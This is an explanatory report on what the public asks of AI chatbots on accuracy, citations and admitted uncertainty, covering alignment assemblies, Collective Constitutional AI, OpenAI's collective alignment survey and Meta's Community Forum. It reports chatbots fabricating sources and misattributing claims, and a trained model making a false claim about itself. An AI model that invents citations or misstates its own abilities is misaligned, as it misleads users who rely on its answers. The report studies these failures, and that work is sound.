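# Accuracy, sources and admitted uncertainty: what the public asks of AI and how far AI systems deliver it

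## What are people asking for, and how were they asked?

Since 2023, companies, governments and non-governmental groups have asked members of the public how artificial intelligence (AI) should behave. Most of the questions concern chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it. Some of these exercises are ordinary opinion polls. Others are alignment assemblies, organised public processes meant to steer AI's development, governance or behaviour. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-governmental organisation, created these assemblies in 2023 to work out how input from society could shape AI development, according to its article *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs joined in May of that year, according to its page *Alignment Assemblies*. Participants in these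 exercises often asked for the same four things: that AI systems be accurate, show their sources, admit uncertainty and not make things up.

Journalists from 22 public service media organisations put news questions to four AI assistants for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. When asked whether Turkey is in the European Union, ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article on the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". The researchers noted that no such article exists and that the EU has no official policy under that name. Press Gazette reprinted the passage in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*.

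### Four demands that can come apart

A system can meet one of the four demands while failing another, so "getting things wrong" is too broad a label for these failures.

Accuracy and sourcing are the easiest to separate. A chatbot that answers "Canberra" when someone asks for the capital of Australia is right, even if it gives the user nothing to check. A chatbot can also cite a real source for a claim that the source does not support. When the EBU's testers asked whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator, the assistant Perplexity said that Tagesschau, a German television news service, had described his rule as authoritarian and illiberal. According to heise online in *European Broadcasting Union*, the cited source contained no such description. Citation support means that a cited source exists and contains what the model attributes to it. ChatGPT's Wikipedia link failed because there was no article,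 and Perplexity's reference failed because the description was not in the source, whether or not it was fair.

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts. A fabrication is a hallucination in which the model invents a thing, such as a quotation, a court case or a reference. A wrong birthday for a real person is therefore only a hallucination, while the Wikipedia article on enlargement goals is also a fabrication. Fabrications often contain real parts, which makes them harder to spot. Nature (2026) describes a citation whose title resembled that of a 2021 preprint. The preprint was never formally published,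 but the citation named *Nature* as the journal and gave an identifier that did not lead to the preprint.

Abstention means that a model gives no answer or responds "I don't know." It was the correct response in the birthday test, but it cannot be the correct response to every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that only outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, and they call such a model degenerate. It would be useless, even though it would satisfy anyone who asked only that AI stop inventing facts.

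Real models sit somewhere between constant guessing and constant silence, and where they sit matters a good deal. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models from that year on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Response | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answer | 26% | 75% |
| Abstention | 52% | 1% |

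o4-mini gave slightly more right answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but someone who mainly wants to avoid falsehoods would choose gpt-5-thinking-mini, which gave about a third as many wrong ones. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right 46% of the time, against 24% for o4-mini. So "be accurate" and "do not tell me false things" sound like the same request but can lead to different choices of model.

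Instead of answering flatly or abstaining, a model can state its confidence, either as a number or with a word such as "probably". Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the model's actual accuracy. If a model marks fifty answers as "80% sure", forty of them should be right. Calibration does not require much knowledge. A model that is right three times in ten and says "30% sure" each time is perfectly calibrated. OpenAI makes the same point with the example of a small model that has learned no Māori. It can simply say so when it gets a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned a little Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The toolkit that the BBC/EBU team published with its study lists over-confident tone as a separate problem.

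### Where fluent falsehoods come from

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It computes how likely each possible next word is given the text so far, picks one, adds it and repeats. It learns these likelihoods in pretraining, when it is trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. OpenAI notes that none of this writing is labelled true or false, so the model learns what fluent language looks like and has to pick up facts in the process.

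This works very well for things that follow patterns, such as spelling, and large models rarely misspell. Arbitrary facts can't be predicted this way because they follow no pattern. OpenAI compares the problem to training a program on labelled photographs of pets. The program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but if the labels gave each animal's birthday, it could not learn to work out the birthday of a pet in a new photograph. A language model can still produce a plausible answer to a question like that. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", which sounds like a thesis in the field but is not the title of Kalai's. DeepSeek and Llama, a model from Meta, each gave a different wrong title.

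Kalai and colleagues show that errors of this kind would arise even if every sentence in the training text were true. Their analysis covers any model that learns to imitate the distribution of language, however it generates text. They reject the popular explanation that the errors come from producing one word at a time, which can leave a model with a sentence it has no good way to finish. People also speak one word at a time. Later training could in principle teach a model to abstain in such cases, but much of the testing that guides this training rewards guessing.

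With web search, the system sends a query to a search engine before the model answers, and adds text from the pages it finds to the user's question. The model can then work from a page instead of from what it learned in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues count this kind of retrieval among the effective remedies in a later version of their argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. But the model still composes every sentence, including those describing the page, so it can still make errors like the one about Tagesschau.

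A link also doesn't always mean that the answer came from the linked page. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* describes how Microsoft's Copilot cited its sources directly in the answer, while Google's Gemini, at the time, gave none. Gemini users could run a check afterwards that searched for similar content and attached links to it, but those links were not necessarily the sources Gemini had used.

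### Four ways of asking the public

How much a demand tells us about the public depends partly on who worded it. In some exercises participants state their wishes in their own words, and in others they choose among options written by the organisers. *Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) describes an experiment in which researchers asked people what they valued in a job. Virtually everyone who was offered five possible answers picked one of them, but when the question was open, nearly 60% gave an answer that was not among the five. A poll that offers "accuracy" as an option can therefore show how often people choose it over the other options, but not that they would have mentioned it unprompted.

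The deliberative poll relies most heavily on the organisers' wording. James Fishkin of Stanford University devised it in 1988, and the university's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* sets out the steps. Organisers poll a random, representative sample, send its members balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. The participants talk in small groups with trained moderators, draw up questions and put them to experts and politicians who disagree with one another. Then they answer the original poll again. The change in their answers is supposed to represent what the public would conclude if it could learn and think more about the subject. At an event in London in 2010, support for making members of parliament and civil servants fully disclose their communications with lobbyists fell from 89% to 59%. That was a demand for openness, much like the demand that AI show its sources.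 A deliberative poll is a good test of whether support for a popular demand lasts once people have discussed it, but a poor way to find out what they would ask for unprompted, because the organisers write the poll questions and supply the reading.

A ranking survey makes people choose between statements. In All Our Ideas, the version that Salganik and Levy built, respondents see two statements side by side, pick one, and get another pair, for as long as they like. They can also add statements for later respondents to see. Each statement gets a score that reflects how often it wins. This method prevents people from approving of everything, as they tend to do when the subject is honesty or safety. A simpler forced choice has the same advantage. *Above all, Americans want government AI to be unbiased* reports that when the polling firm Verasight asked Americans in 2023 what mattered most in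 government use of AI, lack of bias came first with 31% and accuracy second with 27%. But the scores from a ranking survey are purely relative. Someone who loves both statements and someone who loathes both can make identical choices.

In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project used All Our Ideas to have a thousand Americans rank 136 statements about making AI safe. OpenAI had promised to respond. *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes the results. The organisers wrote 92 of the statements and participants wrote 44, including all of the top five. This is decent evidence that an organisers' list misses things or words them badly. It is less clear why the top statements ranked so high. The third-placed statement combined fact-checking, the detection of hate speech and of planned or live-streamed violence, and a refusal to answer harmful questions, and a voter might have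 cared about only one of these.

A collective dialogue starts from an open question. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes several that Konya, Schirch and colleagues ran on Remesh, an online platform. A moderator first gives participants some information and then sends a prompt. Everyone types an answer, votes on whether they agree with a sample of other people's answers, and picks the one they prefer from pairs of answers. Nobody can read hundreds of replies, so software uses these votes to estimate how each person would have voted on the rest. The organisers get answers in people's own words and an estimated level of support for each, broken down by age, sex or religion.

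Support for an answer doesn't show that people preferred it to the alternatives. In one dialogue with 273 people, the prompt was about requests for vaccine information where doctors have reached no consensus. An estimated 55% agreed that the AI should be honest about the lack of consensus and provide sources for all viewpoints, and an estimated 55% agreed that it should "steer clear of the topic all together". No assistant could do both, but the voting didn't make anyone choose. The prompt had also already mentioned the lack of consensus, so the idea of being candid about it came only partly from the participants, though they wrote the answers in their own words. The final rules are further from those words, because GPT-4 turned the most widely shared answers into draft rules, which experts then revised.

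Polis, the tool behind several of the best-known exercises, lets participants write the statements they vote on. Its maker, the Computational Democracy Project, describes it in *Polis* as a survey whose dimensions the participants create. They submit statements of up to 140 characters and vote agree, disagree or pass on one another's, which appear one at a time. Polis is good at finding common ground because its software sorts voters into groups with similar voting records and looks for statements that all the groups support. One common measure multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. If 90% of one group and 80% of another agree with a statement, it scores 0.72. If one group rejects it almost unanimously, the score falls close to zero, however large the other group is.

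Polis is less good at showing how strongly people feel, because they readily agree with statements on it. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations and found that about 82% of statements drew more agreement than disagreement. The software may add to this. From 2018 until early 2025, its formula gave priority to statements that people agreed with. After ten votes, a statement with ten agreements had 121 times the priority of one with ten disagreements, other things equal. High agreement with a rule such as "the AI should tell the truth" is therefore impressive only if it is well above what most statements get. The groups Polis finds also deserve some caution. It always looks for at least two, and to draw its map it fills in each missing vote with the average for that statement, as *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) explains.

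Participants don't write all the statements either. Organisers open a conversation with seed statements, a median of 23 in Gelauff's collection, so that the first arrivals have something to vote on. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) wrote 21 seeds when they asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic. Number 14 was a direct demand for abstention, that the AI should "never provide information unless it's very confident about its validity". Voters read on the screen that the rules came from "people like you".

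Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference, since 275 statements remained after moderation and only the earliest voters were especially likely to see the seeds. That is reasonable for the final vote, but it is weaker evidence that the demands were spontaneous. To reduce duplicates and nonsense, the organisers required people to vote on thirty statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. Anyone who submitted a rule about honesty had therefore already read many rules written by others, and the earliest participants had read mostly the organisers'.

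## What rules about truthfulness did people write or endorse?

Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, went further than most exercises of this kind by training a working chatbot on rules that about 1,000 Americans wrote and voted for. We can therefore trace a demand for truthfulness from the participants' statements to the model's behaviour, and much of it was lost between the two.

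### From 1,127 statements to 75 rules

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the American population in age, gender, income and region. Huang and colleagues accepted only people who said they had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had produced spam and confused statements. The participants therefore probably knew more about chatbots than most Americans did. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it by March 2023, but people can hear of ChatGPT without reading about AI and discussing it.

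These people contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 each by the researchers' count. Moderators from the Collective Intelligence Project cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything that a set of rules could not make a chatbot do. They removed a statement that the AI should be "up to date with all current events" and, according to Huang and colleagues, another that it should take its information from "the latest and most updated database". With such demands for accuracy gone, the final list could hardly include a wish for a better-informed chatbot, though it could include a wish for an honest one.

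To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers multiplied each statement's rates of agreement in the two opinion groups that Polis had found, which had 708 and 386 members in the raw data. They kept every statement that scored at least 0.723. They chose this cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list of rules, because they thought training was more likely to work with a list of similar size.

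Huang and colleagues report this cut-off but not the votes on each rule, so we can only work out a minimum. Every statement behind the final rules had the support of at least 72.3% of each group. A statement with 72.3% support in one group needed everyone in the other group to agree, and a statement with equal support in both groups needed at least 85% in each.

Agreement was generally high. On the median statement, the share of people who agreed exceeded the share who disagreed by 75 percentage points. The median score was 0.70, so a statement could pass by being barely more popular than a typical one. Each statement also received few votes. Even if all 38,252 votes had gone to the 275 surviving statements, each would have had an average of about 139, with perhaps 50 from the smaller group. That makes it hard to tell a score of 0.72 from one of 0.70.

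The researchers then merged statements that seemed to express the same idea, so that no idea would count for more because several people had written it. The largest batch they merged had 13 statements, all about reliability, facts and honesty. Only one, the demand for abstention, was a seed statement. Participants wrote the other 12, including "The AI should tell the truth" and "Ai should not lie". This repetition, which the merging removed from the result, is the experiment's best sign that people cared about truthfulness without much prompting, though they had all read other people's rules first.

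Merging and rewording the statements also changed what some of them meant. One participant wanted the AI to use only "factual, verifiable information". The researchers combined this with two other statements into a rule about facts and accuracy that left out the word "verifiable". Another statement, that the AI should never provide misinformation, seems to have become a rule in favour of the response that is "least intended to provide misinformation". Hallucinations aren't intended to misinform anyone, so on a strict reading the new rule doesn't cover them.

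All the rules had to take the form "Choose the response that…" because Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, works by comparing responses. A grader, itself a language model, looks at two responses to the same prompt and picks the one that fits a rule better. The chatbot then learns to write the kind of response that wins. This method can't enforce a flat prohibition on guessing, for example, because if both responses contain a guess, one of them still wins. The procedure that Huang and colleagues describe also gives the grader no way to look up facts, so in practice it rewards the response that seems more truthful to a language model.

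### Eleven rules about truth and doubt

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the 75 rules in full. Eleven of them bear directly on accuracy, doubt or sources:

| Demand | Rule | The better response… |
|---|---|---|
| Truth and accuracy | 2 | is "as reliable, honest, and close to the truth as possible" |
| | 11 | best assists users and informs them in a thoughtful, truthful and honest way |
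| | 16 | is "as truthful as possible" |
| | 26 | is "most grounded in facts" and as accurate as possible |
| | 62 | "most closely adheres to facts rather than opinion" |
| Misinformation | 43 | "least endorses misinformation" and least expands on conspiracy theories or violence |
| | 44 | is "least intended to provide misinformation" |
| Confidence and limits | 29 | is "most clear about admitting to flaws" |
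| | 68 | is least likely to give information "without high confidence in the validity of that information" |
| | 73 | presents the AI as "not having the definite answers to everything, or anything" |
| Other sources | 37 | most encourages the user "to look to other sources" or not to rely on the AI alone |

The five rules on truth are very general and nearly interchangeable, even after the merging. None covers cases where the evidence is mixed or the model's recall is incomplete.

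The three rules on confidence and limits are more specific, but they would produce different chatbots. Rule 68 is about abstention, Rule 29 is about admitting flaws, and Rule 73 amounts to a general disclaimer. A chatbot could satisfy Rule 73 by ending every answer with a warning that it might be wrong. That would not improve calibration, because a warning on every answer would not help the user tell right answers from wrong ones.

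None of the 75 rules is about citing sources. Under rule 37, the chatbot should send users elsewhere, which leaves the checking to them. It could comply by suggesting an encyclopedia, without citing the particular page behind each claim. The lack of a rule on citations doesn't show that nobody wanted them. The moderators also removed statements about what the product could do, as opposed to what it should value, and they could easily have removed a request for links for that reason. In the collective dialogue on vaccine information, participants did support an AI that provides sources.

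Anthropic's own list at the time, which the researchers call the Standard constitution, had 58 rules. The word "inaccurate" appears once, among six faults to avoid, and four rules mention honesty or dishonesty. No rule covers how confident the model should be before it states a fact, and the only advice to look elsewhere is to ask a lawyer about legal questions. Huang and colleagues see the public list's stress on objectivity and accessibility as its main difference from the Standard one, but the two lists differ at least as clearly on confidence and limits. Anthropic has since changed its approach, and the current constitution for its Claude models includes what it calls "high standards of honesty".

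### Confidence against helpfulness

Rule 68 can conflict with rule 31, under which the better response is "as helpful to the user as possible". Suppose a user asks when a small bridge opened, and the model's best guess, 1931, has a 60% chance of being right. The model could answer "1931", say "Probably 1931, but check with the local archive", or say that it doesn't know.

The last of these is best under rule 68, because the other two give information without high confidence. The hedged answer is probably best under rule 31, because it gives the user some information and a way to check it. It also does better under rules 37 and 73. The bare "1931" is the weakest of the three, but a grader might still pick it under rule 17, which is partly about "clear and concise answers".

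The rules conflict only when the model's confidence is neither very high nor very low. If the model is 99% sure, it should answer under either rule, and a guess with a 2% chance of being right helps nobody. The participants never voted on where "high confidence" begins. Thresholds of 50% and 95% would both fit the rule but would produce very different chatbots.

Both rules began as seed statements, so the researchers introduced the conflict. As in the vaccine dialogue, participants could agree with both, so their votes don't measure how much helpfulness they would give up for fewer errors. Huang and colleagues admit that they did not address conflicts between rules and left the trade-offs to the model. They also weighted all the rules equally, though they thought some probably mattered more to people than others.

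Huang and colleagues asked the trained model whether it agreed with rule 68 as a matter of principle. It first agreed that accurate, truthful and well-evidenced information should be a high priority, but then said that "withholding or qualifying information simply due to lower confidence" could limit transparency. This comes close to rejecting both the rule and hedging. Huang and colleagues nevertheless count the reply as agreement, and they quote only its first sentence in the main text. The model trained on Anthropic's list replied that it did not make value judgements or have principles in that sense.

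### What the tests covered

The two models had the same pretraining data, human feedback and number of training steps, so any systematic difference between them should come from the rules. The researchers also ran most of the tests on Claude Instant 1.2, an Anthropic model then available to the public, to check that their training had worked.

| Test | Public's rules | Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
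| MMLU, multiple-choice questions | 72.3% right | 72.4% right |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 85.6% right | 85.2% right |
| Helpfulness, from human ratings | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, from human ratings | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The ratings in the last two rows come from people who chatted with two models at once and picked the better response, with 500 comparisons for each pair. They are Elo scores, as used in chess, with Claude Instant fixed at zero. A lead of 22 points is small, equivalent to winning about 53% of the time on the usual scale. Huang and colleagues reported no significant difference in harmlessness in their October 2023 announcement, but in their 2024 paper they call this difference "only just statistically significant".

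On BBQ, a test of social bias, the model trained on the public's rules showed less bias than the other model in all nine areas, including disability and physical appearance. OpinionQA compares a model's answers to poll questions with those of Americans of different political views. The public's model resembled every group less than the other model did, by two to three percentage points. The researchers think this was because it more often declined to give an opinion.

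None of these tests measured truthfulness or calibration. MMLU comes closest because it tests knowledge, but it doesn't penalize guessing. It is therefore unknown whether the eleven rules made the chatbot hallucinate less, abstain more wisely or state its confidence better. The rules may also have had little chance to do so, because the researchers trained both models on the same set of harmful prompts, such as requests for help with something dangerous. They later called this choice "likely a mistake", because some of the public's rules may not have been relevant to those prompts. A rule about confidence in facts would matter far more in answers to ordinary factual questions.

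The remaining evidence is examples from prompts that two of the researchers wrote to bring out differences. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model answered no and explained the evidence, while the other model replied that it had no view on such controversial claims. Asked whether climate change is real, the public's model first declined to judge and then reported the overwhelming scientific consensus, while the other only declined. In both cases the public's model gave the user more facts by abstaining less. This fits the rules on truth and is compatible with rule 68, because high confidence is justified on both questions.

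In another example, the researchers asked the models whether they could learn new things. The public's model said "Absolutely!" and described itself as learning continuously. The other model said that its knowledge came from its initial training and did not change with experience, which is accurate for a chatbot of this kind. Huang and colleagues connect the first reply with rule 63, under which the better response "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". If they are right, a rule that members of the public had supported led the model to make a false statement about itself, despite five other rules in favour of the truth.

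### What people chose when they saw the answers

OpenAI already had written rules, in a document called the Model Spec, and wanted to know whether people's preferences matched them. Its *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States.

Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 synthetic user prompts on matters where people might reasonably want different things from a chatbot. Each prompt came with four possible responses. Three were meant to reflect different opinions about the best way to answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models. The participants ranked the four, explained their choices and rated a set of criteria for a good response. They did not read the Model Spec. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same responses according to it.

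People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. This figure probably refers to pairs of responses, in which case chance agreement would be 50%. Agreement was especially high on fairness, objectivity and what OpenAI calls honesty and humility, which includes a rule headed "express uncertainty". To get results for individual rules, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking grade how relevant each conversation was to each part of the Model Spec, and counted only the conversations with the highest grade.

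This is better evidence than a vote for a general principle, because people were comparing actual answers. But the answers in a set differed in many ways. Someone may have ranked a cautious answer first for its tone or balance, and that would still count as agreement on a prompt about uncertainty. The prompts also dealt with contested questions rather than facts a chatbot might not know. Wanting a chatbot to say that experts disagree about a policy is different from wanting it to say "I don't know" when it doesn't have the answer.

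Some of the 80% may also reflect what the ranking model had learned about people's preferences rather than what OpenAI's rules require. OpenAI acknowledges that the Model Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the model had already learned from human preference data, which probably influenced how it read the rules.

The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The last category matters most here because truthful answers can annoy the user. The American participants in 2023 had readily supported a rule against endorsing misinformation or expanding on conspiracy theories. But that rule doesn't specify how bluntly a chatbot should tell believers they are wrong, or whether it should raise the matter if they haven't asked. People who agree that falsehoods are bad can therefore still rank the answers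 to such a prompt differently.

OpenAI adopted some changes to the Model Spec after the survey, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. All the participants could read English. They judged each behaviour by itself and, like the people who voted on rules 31 and 68, did not have to weigh one rule against another.

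Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the criteria from the survey the following January in *CoVal*. For each prompt, participants had rated six criteria from −10 (the chatbot should avoid this) to 10 (the chatbot should do this), and they could add their own. After cleaning, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts. The researchers had built the prompts around twelve rules in the Model Spec, including "express uncertainty" and one on avoiding factual errors.

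The demand for sources does appear here. For a prompt asking whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, participants positively rated a criterion that the answer should support its claims with data or references to real trials and academic studies. Another criterion was that the answer should stay neutral unless there is "overwhelming evidence", which is a more careful rule about confidence than anything in the public constitution. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the criteria included "verifiable and supported advantages" and a list of cited arguments. The word that the researchers had removed through merging in 2023 therefore reappeared when people were looking at a particular answer.

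It is unclear how readily participants would have asked for evidence unprompted. The first six criteria they saw were ready-made, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that these may have steered people. The published examples do not mark which criteria participants wrote. Only the participant who added a criterion rated it, since nobody else saw it. Even so, the ratings suggest that people are quite willing to ask for evidence when the question is concrete and they can see what an answer without it looks like.

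A follow-up study tested whether the criteria predicted people's choices. It used 140 of the prompts and had 982 participants, 685 of them from the original survey. Everyone ranked three responses to a prompt: the original favourite, a version that a model had rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version that it had rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful. In pairs of responses, people preferred the one that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score combines all the criteria for a prompt, so the result doesn't show whether citations or admissions of doubt affected people's choices.

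## Which sources do people want AI to rely on?

People who agree that a chatbot should back up its answers can still disagree about which sources it should rely on. Two projects looked at this in detail in 2023, a year before Taiwan's assembly voted on sources. Meta sponsored a deliberative poll in four countries, and Konya and colleagues used collective dialogues to write rules for AI assistants with members of the American public.

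### Meta's Community Forum

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on the Community Forum on generative AI, which Meta held on the last weekend of October 2023 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a behavioural research company. The 1,545 participants lived in Brazil (336), Germany (402), Spain (414) and the United States (393), and participants in each country deliberated separately. They considered 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave, with arguments for and against, and completed surveys before and after the event. Another 1,108 people in control groups completed both surveys but did not receive briefing materials or join the discussions.

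According to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, the participants met by video in 166 small groups moderated by software. A reporter from the online publication Democracy Technologies watched some of the discussions. Participants had received a 50-page information pack, could speak for up to 45 seconds at a time, and put questions to a panel of six experts. Staff from Meta and Stanford chose the topics, and Meta had made no commitment about how it would use the results.

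Chang and colleagues consider the results generalizable to each country's population. The polling firm YouGov interviewed more than 16,000 people to recruit the samples. Only a third were interested in taking part, and 39% of those it then invited turned up. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar. YouGov weighted the results by age, gender and education, but that can't fully correct for an unusual interest in chatbots. That interest matters less for comparisons with the control groups, because their members had also expressed interest in taking part.

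Three of the proposals were about the kinds of sources that chatbots should use. This table gives the percentage of participants who approved of each, before and after deliberation:

| Source | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed science or major press outlets | 61 → 68 | 81 → 84 | 67 → 71 | 57 → 65 |
| Globally recognised bodies, such as the World Health Organization (WHO) | 78 → 77 | 81 → 84 | 78 → 83 | 62 → 65 |
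| The user's national organisations | 67 → 69 | 42 → 51 | 54 → 61 | 48 → 59 |

After deliberation, a majority in every country approved of all three. National organisations were the least popular choice everywhere except Brazil, but American support for them rose by 11.3 points, the largest change in the table.

The discussions may not have caused that rise. Chang and colleagues also compared changes in the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, with changes in the control groups. Only two of the differences on sources were statistically significant. Relative to the control group, German ratings of national organisations rose by about 1.0 point, and American ratings of science and the press rose by about 0.5. Roughly half of the German gain came from a fall in the control group's rating. The American gain met only the loosest of their three standards of significance. They made 144 comparisons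 of this kind, and about seven would look significant by chance alone.

It is also hard to tell which sources people preferred. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reprints the full wording of the proposals. The first would have chatbots "only" cite science or the major press, while the others would have them rely "primarily" on global or national sources. "Only" is a stricter demand, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. The first proposal also groups scientific journals with newspapers, though plenty of people trust one and not the other.

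Respondents also didn't have to choose between global and national sources. In Brazil, 77% approved of relying primarily on global sources and 69% approved of relying primarily on national ones, so at least 46% must have approved of both. A chatbot can't give priority to both when they conflict, for example when the WHO and the Brazilian health ministry disagree.

### The human-rights condition

Other proposals concerned perspectives, meaning whose view of the trade-offs a chatbot should present on a topic. Support for national and local perspectives depended heavily on a condition about human rights. These were the percentages in favour after deliberation:

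| Perspectives from | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National organisations, whatever their human rights record | 44 | 30 | 34 | 39 |
| National organisations, unless the perspectives conflict with human rights or marginalise some groups | 61 | 70 | 68 | 62 |
| Local organisations, whatever their human rights record | 46 | 27 | 29 | 41 |
| Local organisations, unless the perspectives conflict with human rights or marginalise some groups | 57 | 68 | 64 | 63 |

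For national organisations, the condition raised approval by 40 points in Germany and 18 in Brazil. Before the discussions, it had made almost no difference in Brazil, where about 53% approved of each version.

Chang and colleagues conclude that participants cared less about whether perspectives were local, national or international than about whether the organisations respected human rights. This is plausible, but the wording probably exaggerates the contrast, because few people like to endorse an organisation "regardless of their human rights records or treatment of marginalized groups". The proposal on national sources, which didn't mention human rights, offers a rough baseline. In Germany, Spain and the United States, its approval was between that of the two versions.

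Somebody also has to decide whether a ministry's guidance marginalises a group, and in practice that would usually be the company that makes the chatbot. Yet between 62% and 75% of participants in each country wanted chatbots to cite users' local media and national organisations even when these contradict the company's values. Smaller majorities, from 55% to 63%, wanted international perspectives even if they conflict with local or national ones.

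Some participants tried to reconcile these wishes by topic, according to BIT, which analysed a sample of the discussions. They favoured international sources on widely accepted matters, such as human rights, and local perspectives for nuance, but struggled to decide what counts as "widely accepted". BIT calls Brazil an outlier because its participants insisted on local perspectives. The survey only partly supports this. Brazilian approval of international perspectives fell by 7.6 points but was still 62%. And 77% of Brazilians wanted chatbots to give perspectives from the country where the chatbot was created, which would often not be Brazil.

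### Did the forum ask for citations?

BIT also found "widespread agreement" that responses should cite sources. This finding comes from the same sample of discussions, not from a vote, and BIT's published summary doesn't give the size of the sample or the number of people who raised the point. None of the proposals covered whether chatbots should cite sources in general. One was about whether they should cite local media and national organisations in particular, and another began "When citing a source", which presupposes that they would.

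So participants probably raised the general demand themselves, which makes BIT's finding better evidence of a spontaneous wish than if they had approved a ready-made proposal. But they had a strong hint, because the agenda covered which sources chatbots should use and cite. The finding is much weaker evidence of how many people share the wish, although Chang and colleagues also list accuracy and citations among participants' concerns.

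BIT found the same widespread agreement that chatbots should tell users they are talking to a machine. When participants voted on this question after deliberating, only 3% to 5% in each country thought such a notice unnecessary. But participants disagreed about how often it should appear, and no option won a majority in any country. People who agree on citations could easily differ in the same way, for instance over whether every factual claim needs one.

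Meta seems to have made little use of the results on sources. When it released the forum's results in April 2024, Broxmeyer's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* did not include those on sources among the key findings. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, describes how the forum influenced chatbots' memory, personalisation, disclosure and default style, but doesn't mention sources. In the next forum, in October 2024, about 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed 19 proposals on AI agents. The summary in Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* mentions no proposals about sources.

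People's views on these questions are also fairly easy to change. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six chatbots, either about a policy topic or, in the control group, about travel. Six of the twelve policy topics, including chatbots' sources and perspectives, came from Meta's forum. On the forum's questions, people who had discussed the topic changed their ratings by an average of 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, though some of that change probably came from inconsistent answering. Their average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had at the forum, which was not the case in the control group.

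This result covers all 34 of the forum's questions in the experiment, only four of which were about sources. Hewitt and colleagues find it reassuring because they regard deliberation as a legitimate way to change minds. They also admit that experts have to choose the briefing materials for a deliberative poll and that nobody can do this from a neutral standpoint. A chatbot that discusses which sources chatbots should trust also has to select what to present, and it has no neutral standpoint either.

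### Rules that the American public helped to write

Konya and colleagues began with open questions instead of proposals when they developed three sets of rules for AI assistants, on medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. For each set, a group of Americans first answered the questions in a collective dialogue, with 250 people for medical advice and 300 for each of the other topics. GPT-4 then drafted rules and experts revised them. A second group of the same size gave feedback, and 1,000 more people voted on the final version. Each set took about two weeks and cost around $10,000.

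Overall support was 75% for the rules on medical advice, 78% for those on vaccines and 81% for those on wars and conflicts. No demographic group's support for any set fell below 70%. Support for individual rules varied much more. These are the ones that bear on sources, errors or disputed evidence:

| Demand | Topic | The AI should… | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show sources | Vaccines | say where its information comes from, with links | 92% |
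| | Wars | link to a wide range of sources, encourage users to check them and remind users that it makes mistakes | 88% |
| | Wars | give the legal context, with links to state, UN and other international resources | 78% |
| | Medical | offer research from trusted sources, with links, but no diagnosis or treatment advice | 63% |
| Choose good sources | Vaccines | avoid lay opinions, drug advertisements and other information without peer review | 89% |
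| | Wars | direct people in war zones to trusted aid organisations and warn that details may go out of date | 83% |
| | Medical | take general lifestyle advice from trustworthy medical sources | 80% |
| | Wars | prefer news agencies such as Reuters and avoid social media, opinion sites, forums and politically affiliated sources | 78% |
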